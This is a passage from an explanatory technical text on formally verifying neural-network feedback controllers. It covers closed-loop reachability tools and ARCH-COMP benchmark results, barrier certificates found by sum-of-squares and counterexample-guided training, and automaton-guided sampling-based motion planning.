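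For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, POLAR-Express computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial. It chooses between them only after inserting the enclosure of the neuron's input into each, because the more accurate polynomial can give the worse final result. In one example from the paper, the polynomial whose error interval is 0.00027 wide gives an interval 0.094 wide after the insertion, while the one whose error interval is 0.00048 wide gives an interval 0.051 wide.

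### Why the error grows from period to period

Exact bounds for the network and the plant separately can still give useless bounds for the closed loop. Suppose the plant's next state is x + u and the network computes u = −x/2, so the state halves each period. If x starts between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u. Adding the two ranges then puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten periods the computed interval is about −58 to 58, while every actual state is within 0.001 of zero. The error arises because interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, even though the controller computes u from x.

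One remedy is to bound the closed loop as a single function. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes this for discrete-time systems. The verifier takes the map g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which includes both plant and network, and bounds it over all states in X. In the example, g(x) = x/2. The linear terms cancel before the tool computes any range, so the result is exact.

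If the tool then stores the next set as a box, it still loses the relations between state variables. A rotation by 45 degrees turns a square into a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight rotations the square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This growth, called the wrapping effect, disappears if the tool multiplies the eight rotation matrices first and applies their product, the identity, to the original box.

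Taylor models are also subject to the wrapping effect, because their error intervals are boxes. POLAR-Express therefore keeps these intervals in symbolic form, together with the matrices that act on them, as it works through the layers of a network. This makes computation time grow quadratically rather than linearly with the number of layers.

With a nonlinear network, the errors also reinforce one another. A larger set X makes more neurons unstable, which loosens the bounds on the output and so enlarges the next X. Larger sets slow the computation too. Wang and colleagues combined α,β-CROWN with Flow\*, a tool that encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models, and passed only output ranges between them. The network bounds were fast to compute, but the combination took minutes on small problems. It proved none of the properties that hold, though it disproved two that fail.

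Dividing the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the error, but each variable divided multiplies the computation required. *Closing the Loop* instead places every period in one large graph. It encloses the plant's nonlinear equations between linear bounds, so a verifier can treat them like additional neurons. The bounds for a late period can then still be expressed in terms of the starting state, and the search can split either a neuron or a range of plant states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward propagation with sets computed backwards. In principle, each direction then needs to cover only part of the horizon, so the error has less time to build up.

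### Rewriting the network as a hybrid system

Verisig, the tool of Ivanov and colleagues, avoids a separate network analysis by turning the network into a hybrid automaton. It relies on the fact that the sigmoid σ has the derivative σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with input z, define g(t) = σ(tz). Then

g(0) = 1/2, g′ = z·g·(1 − g), g(1) = σ(z).

An automaton can therefore compute the neuron's output by starting at 1/2 and following this differential equation for one unit of artificial time. Each hidden layer becomes a mode in which all its neurons run in parallel. A layer of N neurons needs N variables for the values of g and N for the inputs z. At t = 1 the automaton switches to the next mode, and the reset computes the new inputs from the weights, returns every g to 1/2 and sets t to zero. The last reset produces the control input u.

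The translated network and the plant's automaton together form one hybrid system, which existing tools such as Flow\* can analyze. The translation is exact, so any error comes from the tool that computes the reachable set. The translation works for the sigmoid and, with a similar equation, for the hyperbolic tangent, but not for the ReLU.

Ivanov and colleagues also prove a result about the network alone. For one hidden layer, it is decidable whether the outputs satisfy a property for all inputs within given bounds, if the input weights are rational and so are certain exponentials of the offsets and input bounds. The proof replaces each input x with the variable e⁻ˣ and rescales to make the weights whole numbers. Every exponential in the sigmoids then becomes a product of powers of these variables, so the formula contains only polynomials and Alfred Tarski's classical procedure can decide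 it. The conditions are mild in practice because arbitrarily small changes to the weights can satisfy them.

With two or more hidden layers, the output of one sigmoid appears inside the exponential of another, so the substitution no longer removes the exponentials. Decidability then depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. Neither result extends to the closed loop, since reachability for nonlinear plants is undecidable in general. Flow\* computes an over-approximation instead of deciding the problem.

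The experiments included mountain car, a standard reinforcement learning task in which a weak car must first back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The task is usually considered solved if the reward averages at least 90 over 100 runs. Verisig and Flow\* proved that a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons earns at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. They had to divide the range into 12 pieces, each of which took between 8 and 24 minutes to verify. The proof failed for positions between −0.60 and −0.59, and a simulation from −0.60 then earned only 88. A test on average reward could easily have missed this, since the failing region is at the edge of the range.

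The pieces had to be small because the network's actions vary greatly between starting positions, so using one set to contain them all causes large errors. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that early methods built on such translations often had large over-approximation errors.

Later tools are much faster. Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six alternatives, including Verisig 2.0, which propagates Taylor models through the network directly. On a cruise control problem with six variables, POLAR-Express took 2.8 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 33 minutes. On a quadrotor with 12 variables, only POLAR-Express produced a proof, in about nine minutes. Wang and colleagues developed POLAR-Express and also chose the settings for its competitors.

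In the same comparison, the version of CORA that Wang and colleagues ran produced sets for the quadrotor that did not contain all the simulated trajectories, so they were not over-approximations. This is a more serious problem than speed, and it can occur even when a method is mathematically sound, if there is an error in its implementation or setup.

### Four tools on the same problems

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition in which developers apply their tools to shared verification problems. Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results for neural network controllers, which cover four tools and 12 benchmarks. No network in these benchmarks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The organisers run all the tools on the same hardware but do not rank them.

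CORA reported results for 23 instances, more than any other tool. It verified 14, falsified seven and left two unknown. Eight of the 23 are variants of one aircraft collision-avoidance problem, with different climb rates and assumptions about the pilot, and five of the seven falsifications are among them. The proof for a cart that balances a pole covers only a reduced starting set. CORA's developers shrank the range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume. The controller in this problem acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the error can grow over 500 periods.

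The table compares CORA with two other tools on seven instances. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds from the α,β-CROWN family for the network and Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown |
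| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | unknown | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | falsified, 0.4 s |
| Navigation, standard training | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

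No tool is best on every benchmark. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach took about a hundred times as long as CORA because it divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables. On the double pendulum, however, only CORA failed to find a proof. On the instances the three tools share, none verified a property that another falsified. This agreement is some evidence against serious bugs, since the tools use different set representations and largely separate code.

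#### Simulation before proof

An overlap between the reachable set and the failure set may be spurious, so only an individual run can show that the controller fails. CORA therefore simulates random runs first and attempts a proof only if all of them satisfy the requirement. Simulating first also saves time. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach needed 0.4 seconds to falsify one requirement and almost 14 minutes to prove the other.

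Ordinary simulation has rounding and integration errors, so a simulated violation does not prove failure. CORA and JuliaReach therefore repeat the run as a set computation from one starting state, which produces a very thin flowpipe. If the flowpipe lies entirely outside the safe set at some moment, the violation is certain. JuliaReach chooses starting states at the corners of the starting set, which is often enough to find a violation. For an aircraft model with 12 variables, a run from the highest value of every uncertain variable violates the requirement within seven control periods.

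#### Training for easier proofs

The two navigation networks are the same size, and both must steer a robot around an obstacle and into a goal area after six seconds. Standard reinforcement learning trained one network on individual states. The other, robust network was trained on sets that represent the uncertainty about each state, with weights adjusted according to the whole set. CORA verified the robust network in 2.3 seconds without splitting the starting set, but needed recursive splitting and 412 seconds for the standard one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 25 pieces for the robust network and 640 for the standard one.

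The theory predicts this result, because a network that responds smoothly to small changes in the state keeps the reachable sets small. However, such training does not make a controller correct. In the double pendulum benchmark, the network labelled "more robust" is the one that violates its requirement, although that requirement also sets stricter limits on the angles and speeds.

#### The docking problem

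No tool has solved the docking benchmark. A spacecraft that starts between 70 and 106 metres from its target in each of two directions must keep its speed below a limit for 40 seconds. The limit is 0.2 metres per second plus 0.002054 times the distance, so it falls as the spacecraft approaches. Simulations suggest that the controller meets this requirement, but CORA's reachable set grows uncontrollably, and JuliaReach proves the requirement only after the range of starting velocities is halved.

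Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear requirement, the only one of its kind in the competition. The starting set probably contributes too. Its highest speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit at its nearest corner is 0.403, so the proof fails if an enclosure overstates the speed by more than 0.007. Wang and colleagues used a docking problem with a smaller network, a much smaller range of positions and a single starting velocity. Its initial margin was about ten times as large, and POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all found proofs in under a minute.

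#### Continuous and sampled feedback

The fourth tool, immrax, cannot model sample-and-hold control, so it assumes that the network responds to the plant continuously, which can change the verdict. Sasaki and colleagues name the single pendulum and attitude control as the clearest cases, but their table lists immrax's attitude control result as falsified, while their text describes the benchmark as verified. The table and text agree on the pendulum. It starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. With a reading every 0.05 seconds, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify this requirement. With continuous feedback, immrax falsifies it because a run from the upper corner of the starting set is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds.

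Both verdicts can be correct, since they concern different closed loops. Sampling causes failures on the braking cart but apparently prevents one on the pendulum, possibly because each held torque is computed from a slightly earlier and larger angle and so pushes the pendulum back harder. A proof for continuous feedback doesn't apply to a digital controller, even one that takes 20 readings per second. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already reported disagreements on the same two benchmarks when immrax first took part.

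#### Progress, and networks in isolation

The 2026 competition reused the 12 benchmarks of 2025, and the verdicts of the four returning tools hardly changed. The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed, after its developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries. Its proof for the double pendulum, for example, took 14 minutes instead of 40.

Verification of isolated networks is a larger and more standardised field than closed-loop verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 benchmarks, with common file formats for networks and requirements. The closed-loop competition still describes its requirements in plain text. Its networks are also smaller than some that tools can analyse in isolation, because a controller's bounds feed back into its later inputs, while an isolated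 network needs only one set of bounds.

The closed-loop proofs also cover only short horizons. The cruise control proof covers the five seconds after the car in front begins to slow down, and extending it to a longer time would require more periods and tighter sets. Wang and colleagues mention the alternative of computing an invariant, a set that the closed loop can never leave, but consider this still difficult for systems with many variables and general nonlinear dynamics.

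## Barrier certificates: proving safety without computing reachable sets

Set propagation proves safety only up to the last period computed, whereas a barrier certificate also covers all later times, because it describes a set that the closed loop can never leave. The certificate is a function B of the state that is at most zero at every starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and can't rise above zero as the plant moves. These properties can be checked as inequalities, without solving the differential equation, but finding B is the hard part.

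### The conditions and why they suffice

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, give each mode m of a hybrid system its own differentiable function B_m. One version of their conditions is:

1. B_m(x) > 0 at every unsafe state of mode m.
2. B_m(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state of mode m.
3. ∇B_m · f_m(x, w) ≤ 0 at every state in the mode's invariant, for every permitted disturbance w.
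4. If a switch leads from state x in mode m to state y in mode n, and B_m(x) ≤ 0, then B_n(y) ≤ 0.

The left side of the third condition is the rate at which B_m changes along the plant's motion. The conditions guarantee safety because every run starts with B ≤ 0, and B can't increase during continuous flow or become positive at a switch. B therefore stays at or below zero. Unsafe states have B > 0, so no run of any length reaches one.

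The third condition is stronger than necessary, since it only matters that B doesn't cross zero. Prajna and Jadbabaie's main theorem requires the inequality only where B = 0, but this is slightly too weak. A counterexample is x′ = 1 with initial state x = −1, unsafe states x ≥ 1, and B = x³. The rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only state where B = 0. All the theorem's conditions hold, but the run still passes through zero and reaches the unsafe states.

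Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems*, describe two sound alternatives. One requires the rate to be strictly negative wherever B = 0. B then can't become positive, because it would have to pass through zero, where it is decreasing. The other requires the rate to be at most λB everywhere, for some constant λ. B is then never larger than its starting value times e^(λt), so it can't become positive. The gap in Prajna and Jadbabaie's theorem doesn't affect the certificates they compute, because their search enforces a condition of this second kind.

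### A certificate for the braking cart

For starting speeds from 0.1 to 1.9, the cart has the certificate

B_coast = (v − 0.1)(v − 1.9), B_brake = 0.095 − d + v²/2.

The first function is at most zero when v lies between 0.1 and 1.9, and the second when d − v²/2 is at least 0.095. The four conditions hold:

- **Unsafe states.** These have d ≤ 0, so B_brake is at least 0.095. The coasting invariant d ≥ v also forces v ≤ 0 at any unsafe coasting state, where B_coast is at least 0.19.
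- **Starting states.** Every starting speed lies in the range where B_coast ≤ 0.
- **Flow.** Coasting doesn't change v, so B_coast is constant. While the cart brakes, d − v²/2 changes at the rate −v − v·(−1) = 0, so B_brake is constant too. Once the cart has stopped, nothing changes.
- **Switch.** Braking begins at d = v, where B_brake = 0.095 − v + v²/2 = ½(v − 0.1)(v − 1.9). This is half of B_coast, so if B_coast is at most zero before the switch, B_brake is at most zero after it.

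Set propagation with half-second periods would need about a hundred steps to follow the slowest cart until it stops, while the certificate needs no propagation steps. The certificate also adapts easily to speeds nearer the threshold. For speeds from 0.01 to 1.99, the constants 0.1, 1.9 and 0.095 become 0.01, 1.99 and 0.00995, whereas a finite abstraction needs smaller cells.

This certificate is another form of the exact value function V from the level-set method. For the cart under its neuron, V is v − v²/2 while coasting and d − v²/2 while braking, so B_brake = 0.095 − V and B_coast = 2(0.095 − V). More generally, with no time limit, V is the smallest margin still to come, so it can't fall as a run proceeds. If V is smooth and at least c > 0 at every starting state, c − V is a certificate.

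If B is a valid certificate, every state with B ≤ 0 is safe, so V is positive at all of those states. B need not resemble V, because B only has to satisfy inequalities, which leave room for error, while V has to satisfy an equation.

### Searching with sums of squares

If the plant's equations are polynomials, B can be a polynomial of fixed degree with unknown coefficients. Each condition then requires some polynomial to be nonnegative on some set. Deciding whether a polynomial is nonnegative is NP-hard in general, so Prajna and Jadbabaie use the stronger requirement that the polynomial be a sum of squares of other polynomials. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals ZᵀQZ, where Z is a list of monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Finding such a Q is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem with efficient solvers.

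To restrict a condition to the set where g ≥ 0, the solver subtracts σg, where σ is another unknown sum of squares. While the cart brakes, the unsafe states are those with −d ≥ 0. The solver therefore looks for a σ and an ε > 0 that make

B_brake − ε − σ·(−d)

a sum of squares. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.095, only v²/2 is left, which is a single square and completes the proof of this condition.

The search is a single convex problem if the third condition applies everywhere in the invariant and the fourth has the form B_n ≤ σB_m with σ fixed in advance (½ for the cart). Weaker conditions multiply unknown coefficients of B by unknown multipliers, which makes the problem non-convex. In that case, Prajna and Jadbabaie fix one group of unknowns, solve for the other, then swap the groups and repeat. In one example, a system with three variables and two modes has to keep |x₁| below 5 despite a disturbance.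 The first pass proved this for disturbances up to 0.005, the second up to 0.625, and the third up to 1, the required value.

In another of their examples, the starting set contains an equilibrium, and some runs stay near it arbitrarily long. A forward computation over a finite horizon can't prove safety here, but a barrier certificate of degree four can. For a fixed degree, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree four in 12 variables has 1,820 coefficients, compared with the 4 × 10¹⁵ cells of the grid described earlier.

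The numerical solvers work with rounded numbers, so their result may slightly violate a condition. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts such methods as unsound unless a separate exact check follows.

The search can also miss a valid certificate. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) gives the example x′ = x, with starting states x³ ≥ 0 and unsafe states x ≤ −1. The function B = −x is a certificate, since its rate of change equals B. To confirm the condition on starting states, the solver would have to write x − σx³ as a sum of squares. It can't, because this expression is negative just below x = 0 for every polynomial σ. The solver can confirm the condition if the user describes the same starting set as x ≥ 0.

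A more basic limitation for learned controllers is that a network with sigmoid or rectified linear activations is not a polynomial, so the closed loop isn't either. A user can replace the network with a polynomial approximation and an error bound, but a loose bound may rule out every certificate.

### Training a certificate against a verifier

A neural network can represent B instead. Training on sampled states doesn't prove that the conditions hold between the samples, so a second program, the verifier, checks every state and returns violations as new training data. This is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* describes a learner that uses only samples of the dynamics and minimises a loss that penalises violated conditions, and a verifier that uses the full model.

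A single adjustable weight is enough to show one round on the cart. Keep B_coast as before, and let the learner choose a in

B_brake = 0.05 − d + a·v².

1. The learner trains on carts that begin to brake at speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and arrives at a = 0.6. B_brake is negative at all three states (−0.1 at the fastest) and falls while the cart moves, so the loss is zero.
2. The verifier looks for a violation at any braking speed from 0.1 to 1.9. It returns d = v = 1.9, where B_brake = 0.05 − 1.9 + 2.166 = 0.316, although the fourth condition requires at most zero.
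3. The learner adds this state to its samples. The loss there is 0.316 and its derivative with respect to a is v² = 3.61. A gradient step of size 0.025 lowers a to about 0.510.
4. The verifier checks again. B_brake is now −0.010 at speed 1.9 and negative at all lower speeds down to 0.1. It changes at the rate v(1 − 2a), which is never positive, and is at least 0.05 wherever d ≤ 0. The certificate is valid.

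A step twice as long would have reduced a to about 0.42. B_brake would then have risen while the cart moved, and the verifier would have returned a state in which the cart was moving as the next counterexample. This loop is not guaranteed to terminate.

Unlike the exact certificate, the new one tolerates slightly less than full braking. This helps with a trained network because a sigmoid output never quite reaches 1, so the braking level u would always be slightly below full. The exact certificate changes at the rate v(1 − u), which is positive for any moving cart with u < 1, so it fails. The new certificate changes at the rate v(1 − 2au), which is at most zero whenever u ≥ 0.981. A verifier that bounds the network's output between 0.985 and 1 over the relevant states can therefore complete the proof.

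For larger problems, the verifier may be a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a formula about real numbers has a solution. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) also lists the network verifiers α,β-CROWN, NNV and Marabou. These tools must bound the controller and the certificate together, because the third condition contains both ∇B and the controller's output.

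### Certificates with kinks

Certificates built from rectified linear units have kinks where ∇B doesn't exist. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that some earlier methods assign a derivative there, while an exact method had to examine combinations of neighbouring linear pieces, whose number can grow exponentially. The paper proves that, under mild conditions on the candidate's zero level set, checking each piece separately is enough. On the part of the boundary B = 0 within each piece, the plant's velocity must not point out of the set that B marks as safe. This condition is necessary and sufficient, so a violation proves that the candidate does not describe an invariant set.

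Suppose the braking cart's safe set is d ≥ φ(v), where φ is piecewise linear. Along a piece with slope s, d − sv changes at the rate s − v, so the cart stays on the safe side only if s is at least the highest speed in that piece. With n pieces of equal width from speed 0 to 1.9, φ therefore rises by at least 1.805(1 + 1/n). It must also start above zero and be at most 1.9 at speed 1.9, where the fastest cart begins to brake, so φ needs at least 20 pieces for a boundary that a quadratic describes with one term.

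### Putting the verifier's bounds into the loss

The loop can also train the controller and its certificate together. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the networks become much easier to verify if training minimises the verifier's bounds on the violation over whole regions, a technique called certified training. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, however, describes such training as often too conservative or lacking formal guarantees.

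Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verifier. Their program propagates zonotopes through the certificate network to bound B over all starting states and all unsafe states. It also splits the state space to enclose the zero level set, and bounds the rate of change of B there. The loss is the total amount by which these bounds violate the conditions. A loss of zero is a proof because the bounds hold for every state. If the bounds are loose, the loss may never reach zero.

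The tests covered 13 systems with two to nine variables, using ten random initialisations of the network for each. Every run produced a certificate. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates training and verification, was slower on nine of the 13. The table shows average times for four of them.

| System | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s, 10 of 10 runs | 47.7 s, 8 of 10 runs |
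| Polynomial, with a parabola-shaped unsafe set | 2 | 5.2 s, 10 of 10 | 5.7 s, 9 of 10 |
| With an exponential term | 2 | 19.0 s, 10 of 10 | 0.1 s, 10 of 10 |
| Nonpolynomial | 9 | 1.1 s, 10 of 10 | 1.6 s, 10 of 10 |

The three certificate network designs that Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared in detail were small, with at most two hidden layers of five to ten neurons each. The form of the dynamics affected running time more than the number of variables did, since the system that took longest has only two variables.

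None of the 13 systems contains a learned controller, so these times don't measure how long it takes to verify one. With a network in the loop, the program would also have to bound the controller's output on every part of the zero level set, and any looseness in those bounds would loosen the bound on the rate of change.

### When no certificate turns up

A failed search for a certificate is not evidence that the plant is unsafe. FOSSIL failed in two of ten runs on the eight-variable linear system, but the other eight runs proved the system safe. Kranzlmüller and colleagues found no certificate for the system with the exponential term when they used their simplest network, within 10,000 training rounds under any of four settings. With a deeper network, they found one in up to nine of ten runs. The counterexamples that a verifier returns during training don't show danger either. They are states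 where one candidate certificate breaks a condition, and the plant can still be safe there, as with the cart at 1.9 metres per second, which stops safely.

Some safe systems have no certificate. Suppose the braking cart can start at any speed from 0.1 up to, but not including, 2. It always stops short of the wall, but its final distance from the wall can be arbitrarily close to zero. A certificate B would have to be at most zero at all these final states and, by continuity, also at d = 0, v = 0. That state is unsafe, so B must be positive there, which is a contradiction.

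In *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, Ratschan (2017) proves that certificates do exist for smooth differential equations that are robustly safe, meaning that the plant stays safe even if its velocity deviates from the equation by up to some fixed ε > 0 at every moment. The theorem also assumes that the set of safe states is bounded and that the starting and unsafe sets do not touch, even at their edges. A certificate can exist without robust safety. The cart with speeds from 0.1 to 1.9 has one, although any constant deviation towards the wall, however small, would let a stopped cart creep into it. The theorem gives no limit on the polynomial degree or network size that a certificate may need, so a search with a fixed template can fail even for a robustly safe plant.

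## Sampling-based motion planning with temporal goals

A barrier certificate proves that a finished controller keeps a plant safe. Many robot tasks also require progress, such as visiting one region and then another. A motion planner searches for a sequence of inputs that completes such a task, and simulating those inputs checks the result. The simulation covers one trajectory of the model, whereas a verifier has to account for all of them. Because planners don't have to bound every possible motion, they can handle nonlinear robots and long temporal formulas.

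### Growing a tree by simulation

A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) starts at the plant's initial state and grows in rounds of four steps:

1. Draw a random state.
2. Find the tree node nearest to it.
3. Simulate the plant from that node for a short time under a constant input. The input can be random, or the one out of several that ends closest to the drawn state.
4. If the motion hits no obstacle, add its final state as a new node and store the input on the edge.

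A node with a lot of empty space around it is the nearest node to many random states, so the tree tends to spread into unexplored parts of the state space.

Suppose the braking cart starts at d = 5 with v = 2.01, and the planner rather than the neuron chooses the braking level. Holding u = 0.5 for half a second adds a node at d = 4.06, v = 1.76. The tree grows toward the drawn state but doesn't have to reach it, so the planner avoids having to find an input that connects two given states exactly, which is hard for most plants. Simulating forward is easy, and every node comes with a list of inputs that leads to it. Once the tree contains a node with v = 0 and d > 0, the inputs on the path to it form a plan that stops the cart safely.

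The simplest way to add a temporal formula is to run an automaton along each branch of the tree as a monitor and stop when it accepts. This detects a solution but doesn't steer the search towards one. In *Sampling-based Motion Planning with Temporal Goals* (2010), Bhatia, Kavraki and Vardi also use the automaton to guide the tree's growth.

### An automaton, a map and a product

Their planner accepts co-safe formulas, for which a finite path can complete the task. It converts the formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the good prefixes, makes the automaton deterministic, so that each path has a single automaton state, and minimises the number of states. For the task "visit p1, and then p2 or p3", written F (p1 ∧ F (p2 ∨ p3)), three states remain:

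- z₀: the robot has not yet visited p1;
- z₁: it has visited p1, but not p2 or p3 since then;
- z₂: it has completed the task.

The planner also divides the workspace, the flat area in which the robot moves, into triangles. A meshing program treats the obstacles as holes and the region borders as lines that no triangle may cross, so each triangle lies entirely inside or outside each region. Two triangles are neighbours if they share an edge.

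The planner uses the map only to suggest where to search and checks every suggestion by simulation, so a wrong edge wastes time but cannot produce a wrong plan. The map can therefore ignore speed, heading and turning radius, and it stays two-dimensional however many state variables the robot has. In a finite abstraction for verification, by contrast, a missing edge could cause the verifier to miss a failure.

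The planner pairs automaton states with triangles, as in the product used for model checking. The same triangle appears with both z₀ and z₁, because a robot that has visited p1 should leave the triangle in a different direction from one that has not.

### Weights that connect the map to the tree

Each pair of an automaton state z and a triangle D has a weight, which estimates how promising it is to extend the tree there:

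w(z, D) = (cov + 1) · vol / (dist · (nsel + 1)²).

Here cov estimates how much of the triangle the tree nodes for this pair cover, and vol is the triangle's area. The number dist counts the automaton transitions from z to acceptance, and nsel counts how often the planner has already selected the pair. An edge between two pairs costs 1/(w·w′), so paths through promising pairs are cheap. The planner then repeats the following cycle:

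1. Find the cheapest path through the product from the initial pair to an accepting one. Occasionally take a random path instead, since the weights are only estimates.
2. For 0.75 seconds of computing time, grow the tree from pairs on this path that already contain nodes. Choose a pair with probability proportional to its weight, and within it favour nodes that have been chosen less often.
3. Simulate each extension in steps of 0.25 seconds. After each step, check for collisions and update the automaton state from the region at the robot's new position. If the automaton accepts, return the plan.
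4. Update the coverage and selection counts, and start again with the new weights.

In the example task, suppose the robot has reached p1, so its automaton state is z₁ and dist is 1. All triangles have area 1. The path to p2 goes through triangle A, and the longer path to p3 goes through B and C. At first every weight is 1, and the shortest path goes through A to p2.

Suppose A contains a bend too sharp for the car at its current speed. After three selections, the tree has reached only one cell of the grid that measures coverage, and the weight of A is 2/16 = 0.125. An edge between A and a pair of weight 1 now has cost 8 instead of 1, so the lowest-cost path changes to go through B and C to p3. If the tree had reached 15 cells in those three selections, the weight of A would be 16/16 = 1 and the path would not have changed.

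Because the formula squares the number of selections, a pair keeps its weight only if its coverage grows with that square. Coverage in a triangle can't grow that fast for long, so the planner eventually leaves any route that doesn't lead to the goal.

### Experiments with three robots

Bhatia and colleagues tested the planner on models of a car, a unicycle and a differential-drive robot, which steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. The models are second-order, so the inputs change speeds rather than positions directly. The workspace had obstacles and seven regions, whose labels changed at random between runs. They ran each case 40 times with a limit of 900 seconds.

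Depending on the task, the robot had to visit the regions in any order, in a given sequence, or in a strict sequence that allows no other region in between. The task also determines the size of the automaton. With seven regions, a task that allows any order needs 128 states, one for each subset the robot may have visited. A sequence needs only eight, because the automaton only has to count completed visits, and a strict sequence needs 29.

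The table shows successful runs out of 40 and mean times in seconds. The middle column uses a map with only eight cells, one for each region and one for the remaining free space.

| Regions and task | Plain tree with monitor | Guided, 8 cells | Guided, 618 triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, any order | 40 (51.7 s) | 40 (4.4 s) | 40 (2.5 s) |
| 2, any order | 11 (55.5 s) | 40 (24.2 s) | 40 (9.0 s) |
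| 2, sequence | 10 (63.4 s) | 40 (14.1 s) | 40 (7.5 s) |
| 2, strict sequence | 9 (63.2 s) | 40 (29.5 s) | 40 (12.0 s) |
| 7, any order | 0 | 36 (362.7 s) | 40 (200.2 s) |
| 7, sequence | 0 | 38 (194.8 s) | 40 (58.5 s) |
| 7, strict sequence | 0 | 36 (322.1 s) | 38 (155.1 s) |

With one region, the guided planner is 18 to 21 times as fast as the plain tree, although the paper's text gives the factor as 25. The difference is larger with more regions. The plain tree solved at most 11 of 40 runs with two regions, at most five with three, and almost none beyond that. This is probably because, by the time a branch reaches the first region, the space around it is already full of nodes that have made no progress. A random state is usually nearest to one of those nodes, so the branch that reached the region rarely grows.

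More time would probably not have helped the plain tree much, because its successful runs with two regions took about a minute on average, far below the limit. The comparison slightly favours the plain tree, because its means exclude failed runs, while the guided planner's means count each failure as 900 seconds.

The triangles made the guided planner about three times as fast when the seven regions had to be visited in sequence, but less than twice as fast when the order was free. With 128 automaton states and 618 triangles, the product has up to 79,104 pairs, and searching it takes time. In *Motion Planning with Hybrid Dynamics and Temporal Goals*, Bhatia, Kavraki and Vardi (2010) therefore introduced a lazy search that reuses parts of earlier paths instead of starting again from the initial pair. They tested it on a robot that switches between four modes, each with its own dynamics. Bhatia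 and colleagues reported in a 2011 summary that, for seven regions in any order, triangles and lazy search together were close to ten times as fast as a coarse map with a full search.

Planning time also depended on the robot. For visiting seven regions in any order, the unicycle took 110 seconds on average, the car 154 and the differential drive 429. For a strict sequence, the car was slowest, at 212 seconds. Mesh fineness made little difference. On the example task, the mean time stayed between 3.5 and 4.4 seconds while the largest permitted triangle area varied by a factor of 1,000.

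The 2011 summary reports standard deviations across runs about as large as the means, so a mean over 40 runs has a standard error of about 16%. The advantage over the plain tree is far too large to be chance, but small differences between the guided results could easily be.

### What the correctness theorem covers

Bhatia and colleagues prove that if their planner returns a plan, the resulting trajectory solves the problem. The proof is short because the planner has already simulated the trajectory and run the automaton on it. But they define a trajectory as satisfying the formula if the automaton accepts the regions recorded every 0.25 seconds, and their proof rules out collisions only at the stored states.

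As in the earlier epoxy floor example, the robot can cross the corner of a region between two records, and the planner will miss the crossing. This is harmless if the task only requires visits, since the planner only fails to count one. If the task requires a strict order, however, the robot may enter a region out of turn without the planner detecting it. The planner also treats the robot as a point when it evaluates regions, though not when it checks for collisions.

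The theorem assumes that the robot follows the model exactly, without disturbances. It also doesn't guarantee that the planner finds a plan whenever one exists. Bhatia and colleagues wrote in 2011 that methods of this type give up strong completeness guarantees for speed and may miss existing solutions.

### Tasks that never end

A patrol task has no finite good prefix, because the robot must visit its regions infinitely often. A finite plan can only achieve this by returning to an earlier state and repeating the steps it took since then. A path in a tree never returns to an earlier state, because every branch leads away from the root.

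In *Sampling-based Motion Planning with Deterministic µ-Calculus Specifications*, Karaman and Frazzoli (2009) grow a graph that they call a rapidly-exploring random graph. It contains a tree like that of an RRT plus edges that close cycles. The µ-calculus describes sets of states through equations. For example, µx.(p ∨ ◇x) is the smallest set that contains every state where p holds and every state with a successor in the set. A program computes it by starting with the states where p holds and repeatedly adding predecessors. The result is the set of states from which the robot can reach a state where p holds.

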